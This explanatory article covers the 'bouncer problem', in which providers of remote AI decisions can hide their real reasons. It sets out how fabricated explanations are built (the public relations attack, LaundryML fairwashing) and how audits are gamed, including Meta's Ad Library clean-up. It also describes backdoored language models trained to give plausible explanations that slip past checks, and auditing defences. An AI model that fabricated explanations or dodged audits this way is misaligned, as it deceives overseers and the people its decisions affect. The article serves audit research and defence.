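# The bouncer problem: remotely supplied AI explanations as audit evidence

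## What is the bouncer problem, and how can a provider fabricate an explanation?

The bouncer problem is the difficulty of telling, from outside an organisation, whether the reasons it gives for an automated decision are the real ones. The name comes from the example of a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour, which is illegal, and blames their white shoes instead. The person can see that their shoes are white, but not whether the shoes had anything to do with the refusal. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sends out decisions with reasons attached can mislead people in the same way.

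*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) named and formalized the problem. Le Merrer and Trédan, computer scientists at French public research institutes, posted the preprint in October 2019, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in August 2020. They begin by distinguishing two people who might want an explanation.

A developer may want to know why her own model refused a loan. She can run the model as often as she likes and has no motive to fool herself. Explanation tools were developed in this setting. LIME, a common one, takes a single input, makes many slightly altered copies and records the model's decision on each. It then fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to those results. This simple model, called a surrogate model, serves as the explanation.

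The other person is an outsider who reaches the model over a network. She has black-box access, which means she can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. The provider, the organisation that runs the model, also runs the explanation tool on its own premises and sends her the result. She cannot tell which model the provider ran the tool on.

### Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?"

The paper's motivating case is a button that Facebook added to its ads in 2014. Users who click it get a short notice about why they were shown the ad. In 2018, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues checked those notices against the ads' actual targeting in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They recruited 35 volunteers whose browsers recorded every ad and its notice, then bought their own ads aimed at the same volunteers. Because they had entered the targeting criteria themselves,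 they knew what a full explanation would contain. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

Facebook never disclosed more than one criterion, though 79 of the campaigns used two or three. When the criteria were of the same type, such as two interests, the notice always gave the one the most users shared. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, but Facebook still told recipients that the advertiser might want to reach people living near them.

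*Facebook's 'transparency' efforts hide key reasons for showing ads* (Goga, 2019) describes an example from Goga and her fellow researchers. They targeted an ad using a list of email addresses and two interests, photography and Facebook. The notice to recipients listed only their interest in Facebook, which they shared with 1.3 billion others, and left out the email address that had singled them out.

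Andreou and colleagues warn in the study that malicious advertisers could hide a sensitive criterion by adding a very common one, although Le Merrer and Trédan cite it as a warning about malicious service providers. Quartz reported Facebook's response that its review process is meant to catch such attempts before an ad runs. Andreou and colleagues did not believe that Facebook was misleading people on purpose. The difference between advertisers and providers matters because on Facebook the advertiser picks the audience and the platform writes the notice, whereas a bouncer both makes the decision and explains it. The notices also left out the auction that determines which of many competing ads a user sees. The case is therefore a good example of explanations that recipients cannot check, but a weaker example of a provider hiding its real reasons.

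Pedro Pavón, a policy director at Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote in a June 2026 update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) that the button is still in the menu on every ad, where Meta is now adding a broader panel called "About this ad". Meta's AI has taken over much of the targeting that advertisers used to specify. Castleman and Korolova (2024) found in *Why am I Still Seeing This* that most explanations for local ads mentioned no location criteria. They suspect that Meta has not yet built explanation tools to suit the new system.

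More detail has not made the notices easier to verify. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) studied 48,511 notices that users in Germany received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. On Facebook, 98.6% of the explanations were specific, naming an age range or a place where a vaguer notice would cite "your age". But the researchers say that outsiders largely have to rely on what the platforms choose to disclose when judging whether such details are accurate. They could check a little more on YouTube, where they ran the same searches from four test profiles. Eleven ads reached all four. YouTube cited search terms as a reason only to the profile with personalisation and search history switched on, and gave the other three only the time of day and their general location. Someone who saw just one of these notices would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

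### What a true explanation would reveal

To show that the trouble goes deeper than sloppy notices, Le Merrer and Trédan set up an idealised case. They take a classifier C, a model that gives each input one of two answers: enter or bounce. They divide the input into two parts, the legitimate features *l*, which the provider may openly give as reasons, and the discriminatory features *d*, which it does not want to mention. A classifier is legitimate if changing *d* never changes the answer:

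C(*l*, *d*) = C(*l*, *d′*) for every *l* and every pair *d*, *d′*.

Any other classifier is discriminatory.

A classifier can be "discriminatory" in this sense and still be lawful, because the term covers not only the use of race or sex, which the law may forbid, but also the use of a trade secret or a signal that users could game. A "legitimate" classifier can still disadvantage an ethnic group. Suppose a bank's model ignores ethnicity but relies on postcode, in a city where postcode tracks ethnicity. The model is legitimate by the definition above, and the bank could explain every refusal truthfully, but its customers would still have a grievance. The journal version sets such proxies aside for simplicity and notes that they would only make discrimination harder to assess.

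An explanation, in this set-up, is a rule: *a* explains decision *b* if, whenever *a* holds, the decision is *b*. That is a demanding standard, and a useful one. If it is true that the club turns away everyone in white shoes, then skin colour made no difference to a guest in white shoes, who would have stayed outside regardless. If the club's rule is that it turns away disguised people over 60, the club has admitted to using age. (The admission counts only if the rule contains no idle conditions. A club that bounces everybody in disguise also, quite truthfully, bounces disguised people over 60.)

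The guest, however, can check only that the explanation describes her, since she is wearing white shoes, and that it fits the outcome, since she was refused entry. She cannot check whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes, because that rule also covers the other guests.

The authors hold the provider to stricter rules than Facebook ever followed. The provider must always give an explanation that is as complete as possible and matches the decision. They reason that if a provider can lie under these rules, it can lie more easily under looser ones.

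### The public relations attack

The authors call their method of lying the public relations attack. It runs as follows.

1. The provider receives an input (*l*, *d*) and computes its real decision *y* = C(*l*, *d*), using whatever features it likes.
2. It builds a surrogate C′ that meets two conditions. C′ must give the answer *y* for this guest's *l* (the authors call this coherence), and it must ignore *d* entirely (legitimacy).
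3. It runs its explanation tool on C′.
4. It sends the guest *y*, together with the explanation of C′.

In step 3, the tool works correctly and accurately explains C′, but C′ has never been used to make a decision about anyone. Both of the guest's checks pass because C′ takes in her real features and returns her real outcome. No discriminatory feature can appear in the explanation because C′ does not use any. The paper also considers doctoring the explanation directly, but judges that this would be hard to automate convincingly.

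A suitable surrogate always exists. The crudest one bounces guests with exactly this *l* and admits everyone else, or does the reverse if the real decision was to admit. Its explanation would be "because it is specifically you", which few people would believe, but a short proof shows that there are many other surrogates.

Group A contains the legitimate classifiers that give the real decision *y* at the guest's *l*, and group B contains the rest. Reversing all the answers of a classifier in A produces a legitimate classifier in B, and reversing them again restores the original. This pairs each classifier in A with exactly one in B, and vice versa. The groups are therefore the same size, so half of all legitimate classifiers agree with the real decision on this guest.

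With two legitimate yes/no features, such as disguise and pink socks, there are four kinds of guest and 2⁴ = 16 possible door policies. Eight of them fit any given decision. A provider drawing policies at random would need two tries on average to find one that fits. Many of these policies are absurd, so the proof shows that cover stories are plentiful but not how many are believable.

The authors then formally define the bouncer problem as the task of deciding whether a provider's classifier is discriminatory from a given number of requests, each of which returns a decision and an explanation. The task can't be solved with one request. Their one-line proof is that the crude surrogate always exists. This is enough because, if one club uses C′ and explains it honestly while another uses a discriminatory C but explains C′ instead, a guest who makes one request gets the same decision and explanation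 from both. Any method she uses to judge from that answer must give the same verdict on both clubs, so it will be wrong about one of them. Expertise and computing power don't help her, because the answer doesn't contain the information she needs.

This shows that a provider can lie and that a single answer will not reveal the lie. It is not evidence that any provider does lie. A single answer can still establish that a club used a guest's age if the club openly cites it as the reason.

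Le Merrer and Trédan softened the wording of their claim before journal publication. They "prove the impossibility" of remote explainability for single explanations in the preprint's abstract, but only "observe" it in the journal's. The argument did not change, and the milder verb suits a result that follows from the definitions in one step. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch wrote in *“Explainable AI” doesn't work for online services* that explanations like Facebook's "cannot be trusted", and both versions of the paper make much the same remark about Facebook. That is right if it means nobody should accept such an explanation as proof, but the mathematics does not show that the explanations are false, since an explanation that nobody can verify may still be true.

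### Two guests in disguise

The paper's example is a club that uses a small decision tree to admit guests. The first test is whether the guest is in disguise. A disguised guest gets in if under 60 and is turned away otherwise. A guest without a disguise gets in only with pink socks. Age is the feature the club wants to hide.

To fabricate an explanation from a decision tree, the provider copies the tree, deletes every test on a discriminatory feature, and reconnects what remains of the branch this guest followed. This takes little computation because it only involves pruning.

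Suppose a disguised guest is 62. The real tree leads from "disguised" to "not under 60" to "bounce", and an honest club would tell her that it does not admit disguised people of her age. The pruned copy has no age test, so "disguised" leads straight to "bounce". The club then tells her, in the journal version, "You cannot enter because we do not let in disguised people."

The next guest is 49 and disguised. The real tree lets him in because he is disguised and under 60. The provider prunes a fresh copy of the tree, this time keeping the branch for people under 60, so that "disguised" leads straight to "enter". The club tells him he can come in because it allows disguised people.

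Age was the deciding factor in both cases, but the club never mentioned it. Each explanation passes the guest's two checks, but the two explanations contradict each other. If the guests' socks also match, the guests form what the paper calls an incoherent pair, which is the evidence that could expose the club.

(The algorithm as printed also swaps each branch the guest did not take for a dummy answer, while the trees drawn in the paper keep the pink-socks branch. The guest's own path is the same either way, and so is the explanation.)

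Pruning produces a less convincing cover story when the decision depends only on the hidden features. The journal version describes a club that admits men, turns away women and tests nothing else. Once the provider deletes that test, only the answer remains, and the explanation for a woman becomes something like "We never let anyone in", which she can tell is false because she sees men going in.

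### Fairwashing

Earlier in 2019, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues had developed a different method for the same purpose. Their paper, *Fairwashing*, gave that name to the practice of making an unfair model appear to respect ethical values. Their method, which they call rationalization, finds a simple model that imitates the real one but looks fairer. The provider can then give this simple model to an auditor or a complainant as the explanation.

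Their program, LaundryML, searches through rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules, and looks for the lowest value of

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × length.

Error is the share of cases where the rule list disagrees with the real model. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women, get the favourable answer. The setting β determines how much fairness counts relative to agreement, and λ sets the penalty for long lists.

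The team tried this on two models. One predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive feature. The other predicted from Florida criminal records whether a person would reoffend within two years, with race as the sensitive feature. In the first scenario, a group of people sues and the company must explain all of their decisions with a single rule list. Among the lists at most half as unfair as the real model, the team picked the one that agreed with it most often. For the census model, the chosen list matched 90.8% of decisions and had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13. For the Florida model, unfairness was 0.080 instead of 0.17, but the list matched only 74.8% of decisions, so about a quarter of the plaintiffs would receive an explanation that contradicted the model's decision in their own case.

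The public relations attack does not run that risk with the person receiving the explanation, because its surrogate only has to match one decision and is built to do so. It omits the discriminatory features rather than optimizing a fairness score, whereas LaundryML's rule lists may still depend on them to some extent. An auditing tool that ranks features by influence placed sex second in the real census model and last in the rule list. For the Florida data, it placed race fifth in the real model and thirteenth in the rule list.

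Le Merrer and Trédan point out that, by their standard, any mismatch between the explained model and the real decision would directly prove manipulation. This holds only if the provider promised an exact explanation. Surrogates like those LIME produces are approximations, so even one from an honest provider will sometimes differ from the real decision.

In the second scenario of Aïvodji and colleagues, people complain one at a time, and the rule list has to match the decision the complainant received while looking fair among people similar to her. The team tested this on 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and whose neighbourhoods in the data showed a clear gap between the sexes. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a matching rule list with zero measured unfairness for every woman. The two methods are nearly the same here, because a company that answers each complaint separately never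 has to make its explanations consistent with each other.

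## Can users expose a false explanation by comparing decisions?

The two disguised guests, aged 62 and 49, could have caught the club out by talking to each other. If their socks match, they are an incoherent pair, which Le Merrer and Trédan define as two inputs with the same *l* for which

C(*l*, *d*) ≠ C(*l*, *d′*).

Incoherent pairs exist exactly when the classifier is discriminatory. A legitimate classifier gives the same answer whatever *d* is, so it can't produce one. Conversely, if a classifier has no incoherent pairs and the hidden feature is, for example, age, every guest must get the same answer as a 40-year-old with the same legitimate features, because otherwise the two would form an incoherent pair. The answer therefore depends only on *l*, and the classifier is legitimate. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it guarantees that if a provider uses a hidden feature,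 at least one incoherent pair exists that could expose it.

An auditor who tries every possible input will find the evidence. If a club records three yes/no features about each guest, there are only eight kinds of guest to try. With 24 features there are 16.8 million, and with 893, the number Le Merrer and Trédan cite for ad placement on Facebook, there would be more than 10²⁶⁸. If the provider uses age only for one rare combination of features, the auditor may have to try nearly every combination to find it, so a partial search that finds nothing does not clear the provider.

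### What the explanation contributes

Finding an incoherent pair doesn't require an explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan searched for pairs using only the decisions, without running an explanation tool. Anti-discrimination groups test real bouncers in the same way, by sending people who differ only in skin colour to the same door, and this would work just as well if the club gave no reasons.

Le Merrer and Trédan call a pair "a powerful proof" of the public relations attack, but a pair alone proves only that the hidden features affect decisions. Guests could also find one at a club that openly admits to using age. To show that the club lied, they have to compare the pair with the explanation. "We do not let in disguised people" is a general rule, and the club broke it when it admitted the disguised 49-year-old.

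Any disguised guest who gets in disproves that rule, whatever socks he is wearing. Users who only want to show that an explanation is false can therefore compare people who share the features it cites and ignore the rest. They won't learn the real reason this way, though, and an honest but approximate explanation would sometimes fail this test.

The comparison also requires decisions that exclude each other, like "enter" and "bounce". Le Merrer and Trédan note that recommendations don't meet this requirement, since recommending one item doesn't rule out another. The same is largely true of ads.

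### The German Credit experiment

Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard it is to find a pair without trying everything, using German Credit, a public dataset that describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels them as good or bad credit risks. They treated four of the features as discriminatory: employment, sex/status, age and being a foreigner. They trained 30 small neural networks on the data, with an average accuracy of about 77%.

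The researchers first picked one of the four features at random and gave it a random value, such as any age from 18 to 100. This changed the decision in 8.09% of 15,000 trials. But profiles made this way can look artificial, and a provider might spot them. For a more realistic test, the researchers gave each of 50 customers the real values of the other 49, changing one feature at a time and then all four together. This produced fewer incoherent pairs.

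If a share *p* of pairs is incoherent, the chance of missing them all in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The number of pairs an auditor needs is therefore

*n* = ln(allowed error) / ln(1 − *p*).

The last two columns below apply this formula to the published rates and are not in the paper.

| Feature swapped | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, as printed | Recalculated for 99% | Recalculated for 99.9% |
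|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |

The printed figures match 99.9% confidence instead of 99%, and the values for employment and age are swapped. Both the preprint and the journal version contain these errors. With the swap corrected, the figures for 99% confidence are a third lower than those printed.

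This weakens the claim that detection is impractical, though the claim still holds for one person. An individual is unlikely to submit 107 pairs of loan applications, and Le Merrer and Trédan limit their conclusion to "an isolated user". A regulator who can automate the requests could easily submit 1,704 pairs, or the 2,555 in the original.

The experiment probably overstates how many pairs a tester needs, because it counts a swap between two customers of the same sex and status as a failed attempt, even though the swap changes nothing. A tester who compared only customers who differ would need fewer pairs. But the models varied a lot. For sex/status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, almost twice the average rate, and a model with a below-average rate would take more pairs to catch. Finding no hit in 1,704 pairs makes a rate of 0.27% or more unlikely, but a lower rate could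 easily go undetected.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, warns of severe errors in the information on how the features are coded. The rates are therefore poor evidence of how sex or nationality affected real lending in Germany, but they still work as examples of how long a search takes.

### Severe discrimination is easier to find

Sex/status required the most pairs because it rarely changed these models' decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan relate this to disparate impact, which measures discrimination as the ratio α of the disfavoured group's acceptance rate to the favoured group's rate, P(B). Under a rule of thumb associated with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, an α below 0.8 may indicate discrimination.

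Suppose a tester submits the same legitimate features twice, once as a member of each group. Suppose also that anyone who gets in as a member of the disfavoured group would get in as a member of the other. The decisions then differ only when the favoured version gets in and the disfavoured one doesn't, so

P(pair) = P(B) − αP(B) = P(B)(1 − α).

If a club admits half of the favoured group and α is 0.8, 10% of pairs are incoherent, and 44 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. If α is 0.1, 45% are incoherent and 8 pairs are enough. These pair counts are upper limits, because anyone who did better as a member of the disfavoured group would add to the incoherent pairs. Selective decisions take more pairs to test, since most pairs would consist of two rejections. Catching an employer who accepts 5% of the favoured group, with α at 0.8, would take 459 pairs.

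The formula assumes that both groups have the same legitimate features, which real groups often don't. The bank that relies on postcode, for example, would never produce an incoherent pair in a test that changed only ethnicity.

### Obstacles and smarter searches

A provider can make any of these searches harder by limiting requests or banning people who send too many. It may also keep its full list of features secret. Then testers don't know which features to vary and may not know which to hold constant. For example, two loan applicants could look identical on the application form but get different decisions because one has missed payments on her credit file. Testers could mistake them for an incoherent pair.

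Users can share their decisions, but in the German Credit case they would have to reveal their savings and employment status. Without coordination, they would also waste much of their effort because many of them would test the same things. Coordination is possible, though. Le Merrer and Trédan point to researchers who ran 43 accounts to study Uber's surge pricing.

The journal version acknowledges that there may be more efficient ways to search than picking pairs at random, and software testers have developed several. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that random generation can have a low success rate and that most later tools search in two phases. They first explore widely for inputs where changing a sensitive attribute changes the outcome, then look for more cases near those. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes how such a search typically takes two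 samples that differ only in the sensitive feature and alters their other features, using a score to guide it towards pairs that get different decisions. One pair is enough to expose a provider, so the first phase matters most here, though the second helps show how widespread the problem is. Both phases still depend on a provider who will answer a long series of requests.

### Pooling decisions and explanations

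Paired testing uses only decisions, not explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked what auditors could achieve by pooling both. Their auditor receives the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people, rather than for people she chooses, as a group of users might if they shared what they had been told.

An explanation in this set-up consists of a region and a simple rule for everyone in it. For the 62-year-old, the region is "disguised guests" and the rule is "bounce". The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule doesn't match the club's actual decision. If three-quarters of disguised guests are under 60, the club admits three-quarters of the people it claims to turn away, so the local loss is 0.75. For disguised guests who get in, the rule is "enter" and the local loss is 0.25.

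The auditor then chooses a threshold γ, such as 0.1. The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ. If a fifth of guests come in disguise and the club gives everyone else accurate explanations, its explainability loss is 0.2.

This club is easy to catch, because a sample of 100 guests would include about 20 in disguise. Explanations that cover very few people are harder to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define locality, λ, as the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. When λ is tiny, an auditor may have nobody else in her sample to test a rule on. At the extreme, a region contains only one person, as in the explanation "because it is specifically you". Such an explanation is worthless, even though it is perfectly accurate and its local loss is always zero.

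Their Theorem 4.1 gives a minimum sample size. For any auditing method, and for almost any population, there is some classifier and some way of explaining it that will defeat the auditor at least a third of the time if her sample is no larger than

c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger of her two error tolerances, ε₁ for the threshold γ and ε₂ for the final estimate, while c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the sample has to grow almost in proportion to 1/λ. She can't avoid this by combining rough estimates from many regions. The proof constructs two types of classifier with different explainability losses, and she can't use their decisions to tell them apart until she has many people from the same region.

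Theorem 4.2 shows that a simple method comes close to this minimum as far as λ is concerned. The auditor splits her sample in two, takes explanations from one part, and tests each rule on people from the other part who fall in its region. Leaving out logarithmic factors, she needs at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. In both theorems, regions a tenth of the size require roughly ten times as much data.

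How small the regions get depends on the model and the explanation method. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the middle sphere gets the opposite decision from the other two. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1 − *d*) of the population. With 24 dimensions, the number of features in German Credit, that is at most one person in 94 billion. With λ at that value and tolerances of 0.01, the constants in the proof imply that an auditor with 4.8 million cases could still fail a third of the time.

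This is a worst case, and real credit data don't lie on nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some explanations of simpler, tabular data can be audited, particularly those from Anchors, a method that looks for broad regions where the decision stays the same. They also conclude that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations", which goes further than their theorems, because those apply to auditors who can't choose their inputs. An auditor who can choose them can make up profiles in a small region instead of waiting for someone to turn up there.

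*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a check of this kind. By the bound it uses, 265 queries are enough to estimate how often a rule holds in its region to within 10 percentage points, with 99% confidence. This number does not depend on the size of the region, provided the auditor can create realistic profiles within it.

### When explanations save queries

The main results of Yadav and colleagues concern honest providers, whose explanations can greatly reduce an auditor's work. Suppose a bank uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant the profile closest to hers that the bank would have accepted. In a linear model, the shortest route to acceptance changes every feature with a nonzero weight and no others. An auditor can therefore tell from a single query whether the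 model uses age, by checking whether the accepted profile's age differs from the applicant's.

For decision trees, the researchers used the path through the tree as the explanation. On census data with a tree nine levels deep, their auditor needed 11 queries on average to find that the model used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. On credit card data with a tree 15 levels deep, their auditor averaged 54 queries and random testing averaged 905.

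These savings depend on the provider's honesty. A provider who removes age from every path would steer the same auditor away from testing it. When the decisions are real but the explanations may be false, Yadav and colleagues recommend random paired testing over checking Anchors explanations. At 99% confidence, their bound requires 26,492 queries to check one such explanation to within one percentage point. If 1% of pairs are incoherent, 459 random pairs would be enough to find one with the same confidence.

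An auditor who lets explanations guide her tests may also give the provider a reason to lie. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers this problem for language models that report how much each part of an input influenced their answer. A verifier checks the report by replacing one part of the input at a time. The paper examines when truthful reporting is still the best choice if the report can affect which parts the verifier checks. At the nightclub, an auditor who tested only disguises and socks, because those were the only factors in the explanations, would never discover the age rule.

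False explanations can still be detectable if nobody has crafted them carefully. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied text-classifying language models with a backdoor, a planted fault that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label when the text contains a hidden trigger. They asked each model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then measured how closely the summary's wording matched the input. A poor match suggested that something other than the text had determined the label.

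The check was tested on two models, five datasets and four types of attack. Without it, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. With it, fewer than 2% succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations, although about half did in the worst one. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts.

Those attackers had tampered only with the labels. When Liu and Zou also trained a model to give explanations that fitted the text, 69% to 92% of attacks got past the check, even with the threshold set to flag 10% of clean texts. A more elaborate method, which also tested whether the quoted evidence supported the label, still missed 46% to 63%. Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". A provider using the public relations attack is more like the attacker who also trains the explanations, because its aim is to produce a convincing explanation.

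All paired tests assume that testers receive the same decisions as everyone else. A bouncer who recognises the testers can let them both in, and Yadav and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot detect when a provider answers her queries using an entirely different model.

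## What if the provider gives auditors different answers from everyone else?

A provider that recognises its auditors doesn't need to give them false explanations, because it can change its decisions until the audit ends. After *The Bouncer Problem*, which dealt with false explanations, Le Merrer, Trédan and several colleagues studied decisions altered in this way.

Providers can easily recognise the testers in a formal audit. Regulators usually have to tell a provider about an audit in advance, and they may have to send their queries through an audit API, an interface the provider builds for auditors, separate from the one its users see. The provider can connect a fairer model to that interface without changing the model its users get.

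### Meta and the Japanese regulators

Meta has done something close to this with scam ads. The Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz described how in a December 2025 report that draws on internal Meta documents. The report now appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

In 2024, scam ads were flooding Facebook and Instagram in Japan, and Meta feared that the government would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue. Its staff had noticed that Japanese regulators judged the problem by searching the Ad Library, Meta's public database of ads. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked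 fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

Within a few months, the searches turned up fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A prominent legislator, Fumiaki Kobayashi, said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the clean-up was not misleading, because Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library.

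*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how a provider can manipulate an audit when it can see the queries. Meta knew which keywords regulators were likely to search for and concentrated on those, so a regulator who found no scams in the results learned little about the rest of its ads.

Meta deleted the ads for everyone, though, so comparing the library with what users saw would have revealed nothing wrong. It is as if a club learned which guests the inspectors would send and actually changed its policy, but only for guests like those. Godinot and colleagues also describe the clean-up as a substitute for systematic filtering, whereas Reuters reported that Meta ran a wider enforcement drive in Japan at the same time.

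The dispute over the ads themselves continues. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to assess and curb scam ads properly, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta rejected the finding.

### Why a single interface is not enough

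Le Merrer and Trédan's group worries about a provider that goes further than Meta and gives the auditor answers that no user would get. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, rewritten by the team in 2026) proves that an auditor who has only the audit API cannot detect this if the false answers pass her fairness test.

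Suppose a regulator requires women's acceptance rate to be at least 80% of men's, and sends 750 applications to the audit API. If the provider's real model meets the requirement, the provider answers honestly. If not, it finds a set of answers to those applications that would pass and sends that instead. Such a set must exist, because otherwise every provider would fail the test, including the fair ones. An honest provider with a fair model could have sent the same answers, so the regulator can't tell the two providers apart, just as a guest can't tell an honest bouncer from a lying one by a single explanation.

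Sending more queries doesn't help, because the provider can treat the new ones the same way. Paired testing has the same weakness if both halves of each pair go through the audit API.

The proof assumes that the provider knows the queries and the fairness measure, and that the regulator has no other information about what the answers should be. An auditor can try to break either assumption. Researchers have already found discrepancies by checking a second source. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. Such differences can come from error as well as deceit.

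### Comparing the answers with private data

An auditor who already knows roughly what a good model would answer is harder to fool. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that uses cases the auditor has labelled with the correct outcomes, such as posts that a moderation system clearly ought to allow. She sends these cases to the provider and measures the demographic parity gap in the answers, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers. She also counts how often the answers contradict her labels, and flags the provider as manipulative if they do so too often. The idea is that a provider who changes answers to look fairer will usually get more cases wrong.

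This check fails if the provider knows the auditor's labels. Suppose she has 1,000 loan cases and tolerates 200 answers that contradict her labels. The provider can look for women whom its model refused but her labels mark as good risks, and tell her they were accepted. Each change narrows the gap between men and women and removes a contradiction, so the provider appears fairer and more accurate.

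The general proof starts from the sets of answers the auditor considers plausible. At least one of them must be fair, since otherwise she could declare the provider unfair without asking it anything. A provider who knows what she considers plausible can answer with a set that is both plausible and fair. Public datasets are therefore no use for catching manipulation, however good their labels are, because the provider can see them too.

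Keeping the labels secret is necessary but may not be enough. The auditor's chance of catching the provider depends on δ, the distance between her labels and the nearest perfectly fair set of answers, and τ, how far from her labels she allows the provider's answers to be. If her labels already favour both groups equally, δ is zero and so is her chance of catching the provider, because fairer answers don't look suspicious to her. If δ equals τ, she always catches it. These results assume that every plausible model is equally likely, because an auditor has no way of knowing which models are more common.

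The researchers tested the method on two datasets. In the first, models used census records from Minnesota to predict whether people had jobs, and the researchers compared white people with everyone else. In the second, models used photos of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and the researchers compared results by gender. To simulate a dishonest provider, they applied four standard techniques for repairing unfair models, but only to the answers the auditor would see. The provider could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, which was the model's entire gap in almost every case.

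The researchers then set the limit on contradictions at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for each task, and increased the number of audit queries from 100 to 5,000. The amount of unfairness that the provider could hide fell to zero only for the smiling task. Smiles are easy to recognise, so all the models were similarly accurate and the provider could add few mistakes without exceeding the limit. On the other tasks, it could still hide some unfairness from audits of 5,000 queries.

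Honest providers would also exceed the limit if their models were slightly less accurate than the best one. A looser limit would protect them but let more manipulation through. Lending seems closer to the hard tasks than to recognising smiles, judging by the modest accuracy of the German Credit models.

### Checking the answers against what users see

The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the audit API's answers with the provider's real decisions instead of the correct ones. An honest provider's mistakes would then appear in both, so they wouldn't show up as differences. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* proposes collecting the real decisions from a source the provider can't tailor to the auditor, most obviously the interface ordinary users see.

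If the two sources carry identical data, as a social network's API and website should, a single mismatch exposes manipulation. But the sources often differ. A hiring platform's audit API might have a field for gender, while its public portal accepts only a CV. To match the two, the auditor could guess each applicant's gender from the last letter of their first name. The researchers call such an imperfect link a consistency proxy. Theirs was right for 94.2% of the French names they used, so even an honest provider would produce mismatches about 5.8% of the time.

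The auditor therefore has to decide how many mismatches are too many. In 127 cross-checks, she would expect about 7 from the proxy's errors alone, and more than 12 in fewer than one honest audit in twenty. If the provider has changed a share γ of the answers and the proxy is right with probability *p*, the chance of a mismatch rises to

γ*p* + (1 − γ)(1 − *p*).

The first part covers changed answers that the proxy matches correctly, and the second covers unchanged answers that it gets wrong.

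Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this using census data and a model that predicted high incomes for women at only 24% of the rate for men. The provider kept this model in place for users but changed some of the women's refusals to acceptances on the audit API. Changing 32% of them was enough to meet the 80% threshold. With 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. With about 340, she always detected it but had fewer queries left to measure fairness.

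The printed formula gives a more optimistic result. With γ at 0.32, it predicts mismatches in 34% of cross-checks, or about 43 out of 127, which an auditor would almost never miss. The reported 70% is safer to plan with.

The auditor must work out the proxy's error rate from independent sources, such as a census, and never from the provider's figures. Suppose the provider expects its changes to cause mismatches in 34% of cross-checks. If it can persuade her that guessing gender from names fails 34% of the time on its platform, she will expect 43 mismatches from an honest provider and see nothing odd when she finds them. More cross-checks wouldn't help, because the number she expects would grow with the number she finds. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare their rule to the one that keeps financial auditors independent of the companies they audit.

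Cross-checking also depends on collecting the data that ordinary users really receive. A provider may recognise the auditor on its public site too, so the researchers suggest changing IP addresses and imitating ordinary users. Platforms can also make the data hard to collect. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission took the preliminary view that both companies had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

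### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues, including Sébastien Gambs, one of the inventors of LaundryML, first work out how little a provider has to change when it knows the auditor's queries. They then consider a provider that doesn't know them.

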